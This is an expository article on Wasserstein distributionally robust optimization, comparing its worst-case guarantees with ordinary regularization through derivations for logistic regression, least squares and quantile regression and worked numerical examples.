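# Does Wasserstein distributionally robust learning guarantee more than ordinary regularization?

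## Worst-case training and ordinary regularization: what is in dispute

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization (Wasserstein DRO) is a method for training predictive models when future data may differ from the training data. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on a sample. Wasserstein DRO finds each model's highest average loss over all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the sample, and picks the model for which this worst-case loss is lowest. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Most of the theory dates from 2015 onwards.

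Advocates value the method for its certificate, a number computed from the sample that the model's future loss should not exceed. Critics answer that for many standard models the worst-case problem is ordinary training plus a familiar penalty, and that the usual certificates protect against sampling error in a small sample, not against later changes in the data distribution. The two sides mostly accept the same theorems but disagree about how useful those theorems are to someone who has to deploy a model.

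### Loss, overfitting and penalties

Write $z=(x,y)$ for a data point, where $x$ is an input, say the frequencies of certain words in an email, and $y$ is a label, say spam or legitimate. A loss function $\ell(\theta;z)$ scores the error that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes on $z$. If data points come from a distribution $P$, the model's expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)]$, its average over endless draws from $P$. The $P$ that produced the training data is the source distribution. Nobody gets to see it, only $N$ draws $z_1,\dots,z_N$ from it. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) makes do with these and chooses the $\theta$ with the smallest sample average

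$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(\theta;z_i).$$

The problem with ERM is overfitting. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in their tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain it through what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The average loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss for a model fixed in advance, but it is on average too low for the model that ERM selects, because ERM favours models whose loss on that sample happens to be lower than their expected loss.

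Regularization, the standard remedy, adds to the sample average a penalty $c\,\Omega(\theta)$, where $\Omega$ measures the size of the model's weights and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Tikhonov regularization penalizes a sum of squared weights, and the Lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which favours models that use few inputs. Both work well in practice, but their justification is less settled. One common justification treats the penalty as a prior belief about the weights, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, object that such priors remain somewhat arbitrary.

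Robust optimization, which looks for decisions that hold up when the inputs are somewhat wrong, supplied another justification. In 1997 El Ghaoui and Lebret studied least-squares regression against an adversary who may add any error matrix of limited size to the data. Minimizing the worst-case error turned out to be a form of Tikhonov regularization, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues believe they were the first to notice such a link. Xu and co-authors found the counterpart for the Lasso in 2009. Their adversary may disturb each column of the data matrix $X$ (all the recorded values of one input variable) by a vector of length at most $c_i$. For regression weights $\beta$, the result, which Chen and Paschalidis (2020) set out in their monograph *Distributionally Robust Learning*, is

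$$\max_{\Delta}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\|_2=\|y-X\beta\|_2+\sum_i c_i|\beta_i|.$$

The worst disturbance shifts every column parallel to the vector of current prediction errors, and column $i$ then adds $c_i|\beta_i|$ to that vector's length. Xu and co-authors also showed that a robust problem yields the usual penalty of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. Bertsimas and Copenhaver later gave general conditions under which robustness and regularization coincide. The idea that worst-case training may simply be regularization is thus older than Wasserstein DRO.

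### Moving probability mass

The adversaries in that earlier work change a table of numbers, and their models don't involve probability. An adversary who changes a probability distribution needs a budget measured as a distance between distributions.

A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(z,z')$ in which $z$ follows $P$ and $z'$ follows $Q$. It amounts to a removal plan, since $\pi$ records how much mass goes from each place to each other place. The Wasserstein distance of order $p\ge 1$ is the average cost of the cheapest plan, brought back to units of length by a root:

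$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|z-z'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Monge began the study of optimal transport problems in 1781, and Kantorovich gave them their modern form in 1942. Computer scientists often call the Wasserstein distance the earth mover's distance.

Suppose a distribution $P$ on a line has half its mass at 0 and half at 4, and a distribution $Q$ has half at 1 and half at 6. One plan moves the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 4 to 6, for an average distance of ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5. The crossed plan moves 0 to 6 and 4 to 1, for an average of ½·6 + ½·3 = 4.5. Plans that split the mass have averages between these two, so $W_1(P,Q)=1.5$. The first plan also minimizes the average squared distance, so the order-2 distance is √(½·1 + ½·4), about 1.58.

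The order matters more when a little mass travels far. Moving 1% of the mass by 100 units gives a distance of 1 in order 1 and 10 in order 2. The same budget can therefore allow rare, extreme changes in order 1 but not in order 2.

The term $\|z-z'\|^p$ is the transport cost, and other prices can take its place. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, require little more of a cost than that it be zero for staying put and positive for any move. In classification a popular choice is to charge for changes to the input and to set an infinite price on changing the label, as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) do in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. (They also leave out the root, so their budgets are squared lengths, and one cannot compare them directly with budgets from other papers.)

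When the distance between different labels is infinite, every distribution the adversary can reach has exactly the label proportions of the training sample. If 30% of the training emails are spam, the adversary cannot reach a distribution in which 31% are, however large its finite budget. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this model counterintuitive and point out that classical regularization implicitly assumes it. The adversary can still move inputs, which can produce a covariate shift, a change in how often inputs occur. It can also produce a conditional shift, a change in how the label depends on the input, by moving a spam email with its label to a region where legitimate emails used to be.

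### From a ball of distributions to a number

Let $\hat P_N$ be the distribution that gives each training point a mass of $1/N$. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all distributions $Q$ with $W_p(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon$. The robust loss of a model is its worst expected loss over the ball, and Wasserstein DRO minimizes that:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

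With a radius of zero this is ERM.

Any ball of positive radius contains infinitely many distributions, continuous ones among them, so a direct search is hopeless. A dual formula gets around this. Under mild conditions on the loss,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{z}\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\|z-z_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

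Here $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of transport. For each training point $z_i$, the inner maximization finds the point $z$ where the loss minus the penalty for moving from $z_i$ to $z$ is highest. The outer minimization then chooses $\gamma$. This replaces the search over distributions with $N$ separate searches, one for each training point, and a search over a single number. Blanchet and Murthy proved the formula for very general spaces and cost functions, and Gao and Kleywegt published an independent proof of a similar result within days.

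To apply this to the example above, let $P$, with its points at 0 and 4, be the training sample, let the loss be $2|z|$, and take order 1. If $\gamma$ is below 2, the adversary keeps gaining by moving a point farther out, so the inner supremum is infinite. If $\gamma$ is 2 or more, the adversary gains nothing by moving a point, so each point contributes its original loss, for an average of 4. The smallest admissible $\gamma$ is therefore 2, and the robust loss is $4+2\varepsilon$. At a radius of 1.5 the robust loss is 7, and $Q$ attains it, since its average loss is ½·2 + ½·12 = 7.

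The coefficient 2 in $4+2\varepsilon$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the largest rate at which it can change as its input moves. For any loss with Lipschitz constant $L$ and any two distributions,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\big|\le L\cdot W_1(P,Q).$$

Kuhn and colleagues show that the robust loss over a ball of any order is at most the sample average loss plus $\varepsilon L$.

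This inequality supports the sceptics because it holds however the model was trained. Anyone who fits a model by ERM or with a penalty on its weights, and can bound its Lipschitz constant, already has a bound for every distribution in the ball. Wasserstein DRO must improve on that bound, either by giving an exact worst case well below it or by producing a model whose worst case is lower. This is easier for some losses, such as squared error, which has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded space, so the inequality gives no useful bound there.

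### What a guarantee can be about

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, a review by Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), lists three reasons a deployed model can fail: overfitting, where the sample misrepresents the source distribution; distribution shift, where deployment differs from the source; and contamination, where errors or outliers have corrupted the training data. The review assigns contamination to robust statistics, which tries to undo existing damage by looking for a favourable distribution near the data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks instead for the least favourable distribution, to protect against problems that have yet to occur. It is meant for both overfitting and shift, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the guarantees for one with those for the other.

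A source guarantee is an upper bound on expected loss under the source distribution. It typically holds with a probability such as 95% over the draw of the sample. It accounts for overfitting but does not bound the loss if the distribution changes.

A ball guarantee is an upper bound on expected loss that holds for every distribution in the ball. It covers the source distribution and the target distribution, the one met in deployment, only if the ball contains both, and the training sample can't be used to tell whether it contains the target. The radius must account for both sampling error and the shift from source to target. If the source is at distance 0.8 from the sample and the radius is 1, the triangle inequality ensures only that the ball contains targets within 0.2 of the source.

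Neither bound shows that the model was a good choice for the target. That takes a target guarantee, a bound on the shortfall

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(\hat\theta;z)]-\min_\theta\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(\theta;z)],$$

where $T$ is the target distribution and $\hat\theta$ the trained model. Suppose a model has an expected loss of 0.9 under every distribution in the ball. Its ball guarantee of 0.9 is perfectly valid. If some other model would have had a loss of 0.1 under the target, the first one falls short by 0.8, and caution was expensive. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, adopt this shortfall as their criterion and complain that earlier theory mostly bounded performance under the source or in the worst case. They also cite a result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, so a useful target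 guarantee needs some outside knowledge of the shift.

### The certificate view and its critics

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) gave the certificate view its standard form in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. They define a certificate as a bound, computed from the training data, on the expected loss of the chosen decision under the source distribution, and they call the probability that the bound holds its reliability. They make the radius large enough for the ball to contain the source distribution with the desired probability. Whenever it does, the robust loss is at least as large as the true expected loss, so it is a valid bound. The main assumption is that extreme values are exponentially rare.

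This argument depends on the choice of distance. A popular alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares how much probability two distributions give to the same outcomes. Every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around the sample must put mass on each training point, so the ball never contains a continuous source distribution, whatever its radius. A Wasserstein ball can contain one. It also contains distributions that put some mass on outcomes not yet observed, which Kuhn and colleagues count as protection against "black swans". They conclude that ERM has a higher loss on new data than its training loss, while the robust method has a lower loss on new data than the worst-case loss it minimizes in training.

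Sinha and colleagues extended this view to neural networks to address adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Their bound covers every distribution within a given transport budget of the source distribution itself, and they offer efficient procedures for what they call "small to moderate" amounts of robustness. This is a ball guarantee, whereas the certificate of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn is a source guarantee. The literature uses the word "guarantee" for both, but a source guarantee does not cover distribution shift.

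Li and colleagues observe that most published bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. That makes sense if the radius is meant to cover sampling error, which also shrinks, but collecting more training data does not reduce a shift in the population. They conclude that the vanishing radius makes DRO a tool against overfitting, which people already use regularization to prevent. But they also name exceptions in which the radius stays fixed, and their own theory describes what a fixed radius gains and loses under a given shift.

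The way the radius is chosen in practice adds to the suspicion. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find the radius from their theorem too conservative and recommend choosing it by cross-validation (trying several values on held-out parts of the sample) or by the bootstrap, which resamples the data. This is sensible advice, but the held-out data also come from the source distribution, so a radius chosen for its performance on them is a tuning parameter much like the penalty weight $c$ and contains no information about the target.

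For linear and logistic regression with suitable transport costs, the robust problem is exactly a penalized one. Blanchet and colleagues count this in the method's favour because it shows that the Lasso, ridge regression and other well-known estimators are distributionally robust "in a precise sense". This gives their penalties a meaning, and the transport cost determines which norm to penalize. A sceptic can argue that if the two problems have the same solution, a statistician who has never heard of the Wasserstein distance but picks the same penalty weight gets the same model and the same guarantee. Where the equivalence holds, an advocate has no obvious answer to this. Sinha and colleagues reply that the conversion into a penalty works only for a limited class of convex losses and transport costs, which excludes deep networks.

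## Linear and logistic regression: the robust problem is a penalized one

The sceptic's argument is strongest for logistic regression and least squares, where a suitable transport cost makes the robust problem exactly equivalent to a penalized one at every radius. Both derivations start from the dual formula and need only elementary calculus. They also show how the adversary allocates its budget, which the final formulas do not show.

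### Logistic regression in order 1

Logistic regression predicts one of two labels, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$. The model is a vector $\beta$ with one weight for each input variable, and for now it has no intercept (constant term). It gives the label $y$ at input $x$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=y\,\beta^\top x$ is the margin. A positive margin means the model favours the correct label. The log-loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A model whose weights are all zero gives both labels a probability of one half at every input, so its log-loss is always $\log 2\approx0.693$.

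Two facts carry the derivation. As the margin falls, the log-loss rises at a rate that is always below 1 and approaches 1 for very negative margins. And a move of the input by $\Delta$ lowers the margin by at most $\|\beta\|_*\|\Delta\|$, where

$$\|\beta\|_*=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le1}\beta^\top\Delta$$

is the dual norm, the most that a move of length 1 can change the model's score.

Let the adversary pay $\|x-x'\|$ to move an input and an infinite price to change a label, and take order 1. For each training point, the dual formula then requires

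$$\sup_x\big[\log(1+e^{-y_i\beta^\top x})-\gamma\|x-x_i\|\big].$$

If $\gamma\ge\|\beta\|_*$, a move of length $t$ raises the loss by at most $\|\beta\|_*t$ and costs $\gamma t$, so the adversary does best to leave the point alone, and the supremum is the original loss. If $\gamma<\|\beta\|_*$, the adversary moves the point in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. Far out, the loss grows by almost $\|\beta\|_*$ per unit of distance while the cost grows by only $\gamma$, so the supremum is infinite. The outer minimization therefore settles on $\gamma=\|\beta\|_*$, and

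$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\beta;z)]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log(1+e^{-y_i\beta^\top x_i})+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*.$$

This is penalized logistic regression, with the radius as the penalty weight. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) obtained it as a limiting case. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) derived it directly, using a duality theorem that allows infinite transport costs. The 2016 paper also proved the same formula for the support vector machine, whose loss $\max(0,1-m)$ also has a steepest slope of 1.

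### Least squares in order 2

Least squares predicts a number $y$ by $\beta^\top x$, and its loss is the square of the error $r=y-\beta^\top x$. With the Wasserstein distance of order 1, the adversary could make the average loss arbitrarily large by moving a tiny share of the data far enough. Order 2 prevents this because the transport cost then grows with the square of the distance, as the loss does.

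Keep the labels fixed again and write $b=\|\beta\|_*$. Moving $x_i$ by a distance $t$ can increase the size of the error from $|r_i|$ to at most $|r_i|+bt$, and some direction achieves this. The inner problem for each point is therefore

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\big[(|r_i|+bt)^2-\gamma t^2\big].$$

For $\gamma<b^2$ it has no upper limit. For $\gamma>b^2$ the best distance is $t=b|r_i|/(\gamma-b^2)$, which gives a value of $r_i^2\,\gamma/(\gamma-b^2)$. With $M$ for the mean squared error on the sample, the outer problem is to minimize

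$$\gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-b^2}\,M$$

over $\gamma>b^2$. The minimum lies at $\gamma=b^2+b\sqrt M/\varepsilon$, and substitution gives

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(y-\beta^\top x)^2\big]=\big(\sqrt M+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

The weights that minimize a nonnegative quantity also minimize its square, so robust training minimizes $\sqrt M+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. Suppose the transport cost measures a move by the largest change in any single input variable. A move of length 1 can then change every variable by 1, so the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The robust problem is then the square-root Lasso, a variant of the Lasso that statisticians value because they can choose a good penalty weight without knowing how noisy the labels are. Blanchet and colleagues believe they were the first to report this equivalence.

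The two results follow one pattern. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, consider losses that are the $r$-th power of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, and give conditions under which the robust loss of order $r$ is

$$\Big[\big(\text{average loss}\big)^{1/r}+L\varepsilon\Big]^r.$$

Logistic regression is the case $r=1$ and least squares is the case $r=2$. Wu, Li and Mao (2022) prove in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, for linear models with fixed labels, only the losses on their list allow an exact formula of this kind.

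Neither derivation produces the most common penalty, the sum of squared weights. But Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result that, in classification, for every radius there is a weight $c$ at which the squared penalty has the same solution as the unsquared one, and vice versa. Someone who uses the squared penalty can therefore get the same models, but can't interpret $c$ as a radius.

However, two problems with the same minimum can still produce different models. Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of the label, such as the level that demand will stay below 90% of the time. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, show that for orders above 1 the robust problem and its penalized counterpart have the same minimum and the same slopes but different intercepts. For the 90% quantile in order 2, the robust intercept is higher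 by $\tfrac43\,\varepsilon\,\|(\beta,-1)\|_*$ under their formula. (The $-1$ appears because the adversary may move labels here.) Samples tend to underestimate extreme quantiles, so the higher intercept helps at small radii. Solving only the penalized problem would miss this correction, which gives the robust formulation a small advantage.

### The certificate belongs to the model

A logistic model with an average log-loss of 0.30 on the training sample and a weight norm $\|\beta\|_*$ of 3 has a robust loss of 0.30 + 0.1·3 = 0.60 at a radius of 0.1. The robust loss rises by 0.03 for each additional 0.01 of radius and reaches 0.693, the log-loss of guessing with equal probabilities, at a radius of about 0.13. Beyond that radius, the bound no longer guarantees that the model is better than guessing.

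A second model has a higher training loss of 0.38 but a weight norm of only 1.5. Its robust loss at a radius of 0.1 is 0.53.

| Radius | Loss 0.30, norm 3 | Loss 0.38, norm 1.5 | Zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.380 | 0.693 |
| 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.455 | 0.693 |
| 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.530 | 0.693 |
| 0.13 | 0.690 | 0.575 | 0.693 |
| 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.680 | 0.693 |

The calculation uses only the average loss and the norm, so it does not matter whether the second model came from robust training, a squared penalty, gradient descent stopped early, or a guess. The calculation also holds for all weight vectors at once, so it remains valid when the weights are chosen after looking at the data. Robust training at a radius of 0.1 could not have produced the first model, because it would have found the second model or a better one.

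The same holds outside logistic regression, because the Lipschitz bound covers any loss with a finite Lipschitz constant. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) shows that, for the Wasserstein distance of order 1, this bound is exact if the loss attains its steepest slope infinitely far out. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the bound is exact for every convex loss on an unbounded space.

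The certificate therefore applies to a model regardless of how it was trained. Robust training selects the model with the lowest bound at a given radius $\varepsilon$, and for logistic regression, penalized training with $c=\varepsilon$ selects the same model. A practitioner who picked $c$ by cross-validation can still compute the bound at any other radius. That bound will be somewhat higher than the best available one, and the difference is the only loss from ignoring the robust formulation.

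### What an infinite label price leaves out

Both derivations ruled out label changes by treating different labels as infinitely far apart. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues began in 2015 with a finite distance $\kappa$ between the two labels, so their general formula accounts for label changes, which the classical penalty omits.

With a finite price the adversary has two ways to spend its money. Changing the label of a point with margin $m$ raises its loss by exactly $m$, because $\log(1+e^{m})-\log(1+e^{-m})=m$. Spending the same $\kappa$ on moving inputs raises the total by up to $\kappa\|\beta\|_*$. A label change is therefore the better buy only at points whose margin exceeds $\kappa\|\beta\|_*$, which are the points that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence. The robust loss becomes

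$$\min_{\lambda\ge\|\beta\|_*}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max(0,\,m_i-\lambda\kappa)\Big\}.$$

The last sum is a second penalty, which discourages overconfidence about labels that may be wrong. It shrinks as $\kappa$ grows, and as $\kappa$ tends to infinity only the classical penalty remains. In the 2015 paper, $\kappa$ represents the analyst's trust in the training labels.

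Because changing a label counts as an infinite distance, the certificate covers only distributions with the same label frequencies as the training sample, and it can fail in ordinary circumstances. Suppose the first model in the table predicts a disease that 10% of the training patients have. Its average log-loss is 0.2 on healthy patients and 1.2 on sick ones, or 0.30 overall. The hospital then starts using the model in a specialist clinic where half the patients are sick, but where each group looks just as it did in the sample. The loss is now ½·0.2 + ½·1.2 = 0.70, above the certified 0.60. A larger radius would raise the bound past 0.70, but the bound would hold for the clinic only by coincidence, since the clinic's distribution is at an infinite distance from the sample.

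The penalty does protect against a few changed labels. If $\kappa$ is at least the length of the longest training input, no margin can exceed $\kappa\|\beta\|_*$, so the second penalty vanishes and the classical formula is exact even though $\kappa$ is finite. But the adversary can change the labels of at most a share $\varepsilon/\kappa$ of the data. With inputs of length up to 5 and a radius of 0.1, that share is at most 2%, and the clinic would need protection against changes to 40% of the labels.

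The condition is stranger for regression, where giving label changes an infinite transport cost amounts to assuming that every future label already appears in the training sample, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out. A ball around a sample of house sales, for example, would contain no sale at a price missing from the sample. The adversary can sometimes be allowed to move labels without changing the fitted model. If the transport cost is the largest change in any one coordinate, labels included, the penalty in Blanchet and colleagues becomes the sum of absolute weights plus 1. The constant does not affect which weights are best, so the square-root Lasso gives the same model as before, but its certificate rises from $(\sqrt M+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_1)^2$ to $(\sqrt M+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_1+\varepsilon)^2$.

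Even when changing a label has infinite transport cost, the same input can occur with both labels, because the adversary can move a healthy patient and a sick one to the same input at a finite cost. The 2015 paper's interpretation of the infinite cost as a belief that the input determines the label is therefore too strong. The 2019 paper keeps only a milder interpretation, that the recorded labels are free of error.

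### How the adversary reaches the bound

The logistic bound of 0.60 is a supremum that no distribution in the ball attains. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a sequence of distributions that approaches it. The adversary leaves all training points but one in place and moves a small fraction of the remaining point's probability mass away. The smaller the fraction, the farther the adversary can move it while keeping the distribution in the ball.

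Take the first model again, with its norm of 3 and radius of 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that the adversary works on points with a margin of 2, whose log-loss is 0.127. It can spend its budget in several ways:

| Share of the data moved | Distance | New margin | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1 | −1 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 10 | −28 | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 100 | −298 | 0.298 |

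The limit is 0.3, the full penalty. A small shift of the whole population, which is how many people picture distribution shift, raises the loss by less than a seventh of what the certificate allows for. Almost all of the penalty protects against a few implausible outliers, inputs a hundred units away that still carry their old label.

This makes the certificate valid but often loose. Real inputs have limits (pixel intensities lie in a known range, and blood glucose cannot be negative), and an adversary who must respect them cannot follow the sequence to its end. These limits can be added to the robust problem, but it then no longer reduces to adding a norm penalty. For the support vector machine and other piecewise linear losses, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the problem with these limits is still convex and solvable with standard software. For logistic regression on a bounded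 set, the problem is intractable in general, although they cite a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra that can be applied to it.

For least squares, by contrast, the adversary at the optimal $\gamma$ in the derivation above moves point $i$ by $\varepsilon|r_i|/\sqrt M$, so every error grows by the same factor, $1+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*/\sqrt M$. For a model with a root mean squared error of 2, a weight norm of 1.5 and a radius of 0.2, each error grows by 15% and the mean squared error rises from 4 to 5.29. This distribution exists and lies in the ball. It also looks much more plausible, since every point moves a little and the worst-predicted points move most.

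### When the robust weights are zero

The bound on a fixed model rises linearly with the radius, but a model with zero weights has a robust loss of 0.693 at every radius. Beyond some radius, robust training therefore gives zero weights. For logistic regression without an intercept, one can calculate that radius exactly.

Suppose the inputs with label +1 have the average $\mu$ and those with label −1 the average $-\mu$. The log-loss is convex, so it lies above its tangent at a margin of zero, which means $\log(1+e^{-m})\ge\log2-m/2$. The average margin is $\beta^\top\mu$, whatever the share of each class and however widely the inputs scatter around their averages. Hence

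$$\text{robust loss}\ \ge\ \log2-\tfrac12\beta^\top\mu+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\ \ge\ \log2+\|\beta\|_*\big(\varepsilon-\tfrac12\|\mu\|\big).$$

Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\tfrac12\|\mu\|$, no weight vector has a lower robust loss than the zero vector. Below this radius, a small step away from zero in the right direction lowers the robust loss, so the threshold is exact. If the class averages lie 2 units apart, robust training returns zero weights once the radius reaches 0.5.

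When the two labels are equally common, the model's weights reach zero while every distribution in the ball still has some difference between the class averages. To remove that difference, the adversary would have to move the data by $\|\mu\|$ on average, twice the threshold. The factor of two comes from the outliers. Near zero weights, an ordinary point lowers the loss at a rate of ½ per unit of margin, while a point moved far enough away raises it at a rate of 1. If one label's share is a quarter or less, however, the adversary can, at the threshold radius, shift that whole class until its average matches the other's.

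Even with an intercept, the model's weights go to zero at a large enough radius, and it then predicts the training frequency of each label for every input. Its certificate depends only on those frequencies, which are the same for every distribution in the Wasserstein ball because labels cannot be changed.

In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) found this collapse in practice. They trained robust logistic regression on 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer dataset and recorded its maximum confidence, the highest probability it gave to either label at any input. This maximum fell to 0.5 at a radius far smaller than the distance between the training sample and the test data. The model performed best on the test data at a radius of about 1% of that distance.

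For each of several standard classification datasets, they then calculated the smallest radius at which the ball around the labelled sample contained the distribution of the full dataset, and trained at that radius. On all but one dataset, the classifier gave both labels equal probability and the certificate was no better than random guessing, even with 1,000 labelled examples. These experiments involved no distribution shift, so the ball had to cover only the difference between a sample and the dataset it came from. A ball that also had to cover a change in the population would need to be even larger.

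This makes it hard to get a useful certificate for a shifted target just by enlarging the radius. Frogner and colleagues address this by removing from the ball all distributions whose inputs don't match a collection of unlabelled data, and by restricting the label frequencies to an interval. At the same radii, the resulting certificates were better than a coin flip on every dataset. Training then solves a dual problem with a variable for each labelled point instead of penalizing the weights, so here the robust formulation gives something that the ordinary penalty doesn't. The guarantee depends on the unlabelled data coming from the distribution where the model will be used.

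### What defenders gain from the equivalence

According to Chu and colleagues, the penalized form is easier to compute, while the robust form lets the user express the geometry of the data through the transport cost and understand the level of robustness through the radius.

How the transport cost measures changes to the inputs determines which norm of the weights to penalize. If every input variable may be slightly wrong at the same time, the natural cost is the largest change in any one of them, and the matching penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. If the budget limits the total change across all variables, the adversary does best to change only the variable with the largest absolute weight, and the penalty is that absolute weight. The cost can also count changes in some variables more heavily than others. Suppose a laboratory measures blood sodium ten times as precisely as patients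 report their alcohol consumption, and the analyst counts changes in sodium ten times as heavily. If the cost is the largest of these scaled changes, the penalty on the sodium weight is a tenth of the penalty on the alcohol weight. An analyst could have chosen such penalties by instinct, but the transport cost gives a reason for them that a colleague can check.

In order 1, the radius is the largest average distance that the adversary may move the data, so the penalty weight can be set in the units of the data. Consider a model whose inputs are readings from a set of thermometers, each of which may drift by up to half a degree after installation. If distance is measured by the largest change in any one reading, this drift moves the training sample by at most 0.5, so the analyst can set $\varepsilon=0.5$ plus an allowance for sampling error. This is an advantage over cross-validation, which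 cannot detect drift that has not happened yet. The same bound on the loss applies to any model with known weights, but the analyst still needs the transport argument to know that 0.5 is the right number to multiply the norm by.

Blanchet and colleagues use the radius to choose the penalty weight without cross-validation. They choose the smallest ball that, with a probability such as 95%, contains at least one distribution for which the true weights would be the best choice. This radius can be much smaller than one chosen so that the ball contains the source distribution, and it leads to penalty weights similar to those that statisticians had already derived by other means. On a diabetes dataset with 142 training and 300 test examples, their rule gave a mean squared test error of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the square-root Lasso with cross-validation and 1.38 for least squares without a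 penalty. The rule therefore did about as well as cross-validation and needed only one fit. But it accounts only for sampling error, so it uses no more information about a shifted target than cross-validation does.

The third gain is that the adversary's solution is a dataset. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give convex programs that compute a worst-case distribution for any fixed model, and suggest using it for stress tests. How useful such a test is depends on the loss. For logistic regression with unbounded inputs, the test would only move a tiny fraction of one training point's weight toward infinity, and an engineer would learn nothing about the model from it. For least squares, the worst case is a full altered sample in which every point has moved parallel to the same line, by an amount proportional to its error. From the line's direction, an engineer can see which combination of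 inputs the model relies on most and judge whether the inputs could really change together in that way.

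## Curved and bounded losses: where the worst case is more than a penalty

The exact formulas for linear and logistic regression require a loss of the right shape and an adversary who can move inputs as far as the radius allows. Many other problems don't meet both conditions. If the loss is smooth and the radius is small, the robust loss is still close to the average loss plus a penalty, but the penalty depends on how steep the loss is at the training points. This approximation can be far off when the radius is larger, the loss has jumps, or the inputs are bounded.

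### A penalty on steepness

Take a smooth loss and an order $p$ above 1. Let $g_i=\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_i)\|_*$ be the steepness of the loss at training point $z_i$, the fastest rate at which the loss can rise as that point moves. (This gradient is with respect to the data. Training algorithms use the gradient with respect to the parameters.) If the adversary moves $z_i$ by a short distance $t_i$, the loss there rises by at most about $g_it_i$. In order 2 the average of $t_i^2$ may not exceed $\varepsilon^2$, so the adversary does best to move each point in proportion to its steepness, and

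$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\theta;z_i)+\varepsilon\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For other orders $p$, the exponent is $q=p/(p-1)$ instead of 2. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) proved this approximation in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* by bounding the robust loss from above and below.

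The remainder depends on how fast the gradient changes. If the gradient changes by at most $h$ per unit of distance, a move of length $t$ raises the loss by at most $g_it+\tfrac12ht^2$, and in order 2 the approximation is wrong by at most $\tfrac12h\varepsilon^2$ in either direction. For least squares, the steepness at point $i$ is $2|r_i|\,\|\beta\|_*$, so the approximation gives $M+2\varepsilon\sqrt M\|\beta\|_*$. The exact value is $(\sqrt M+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$, which is larger by $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$.

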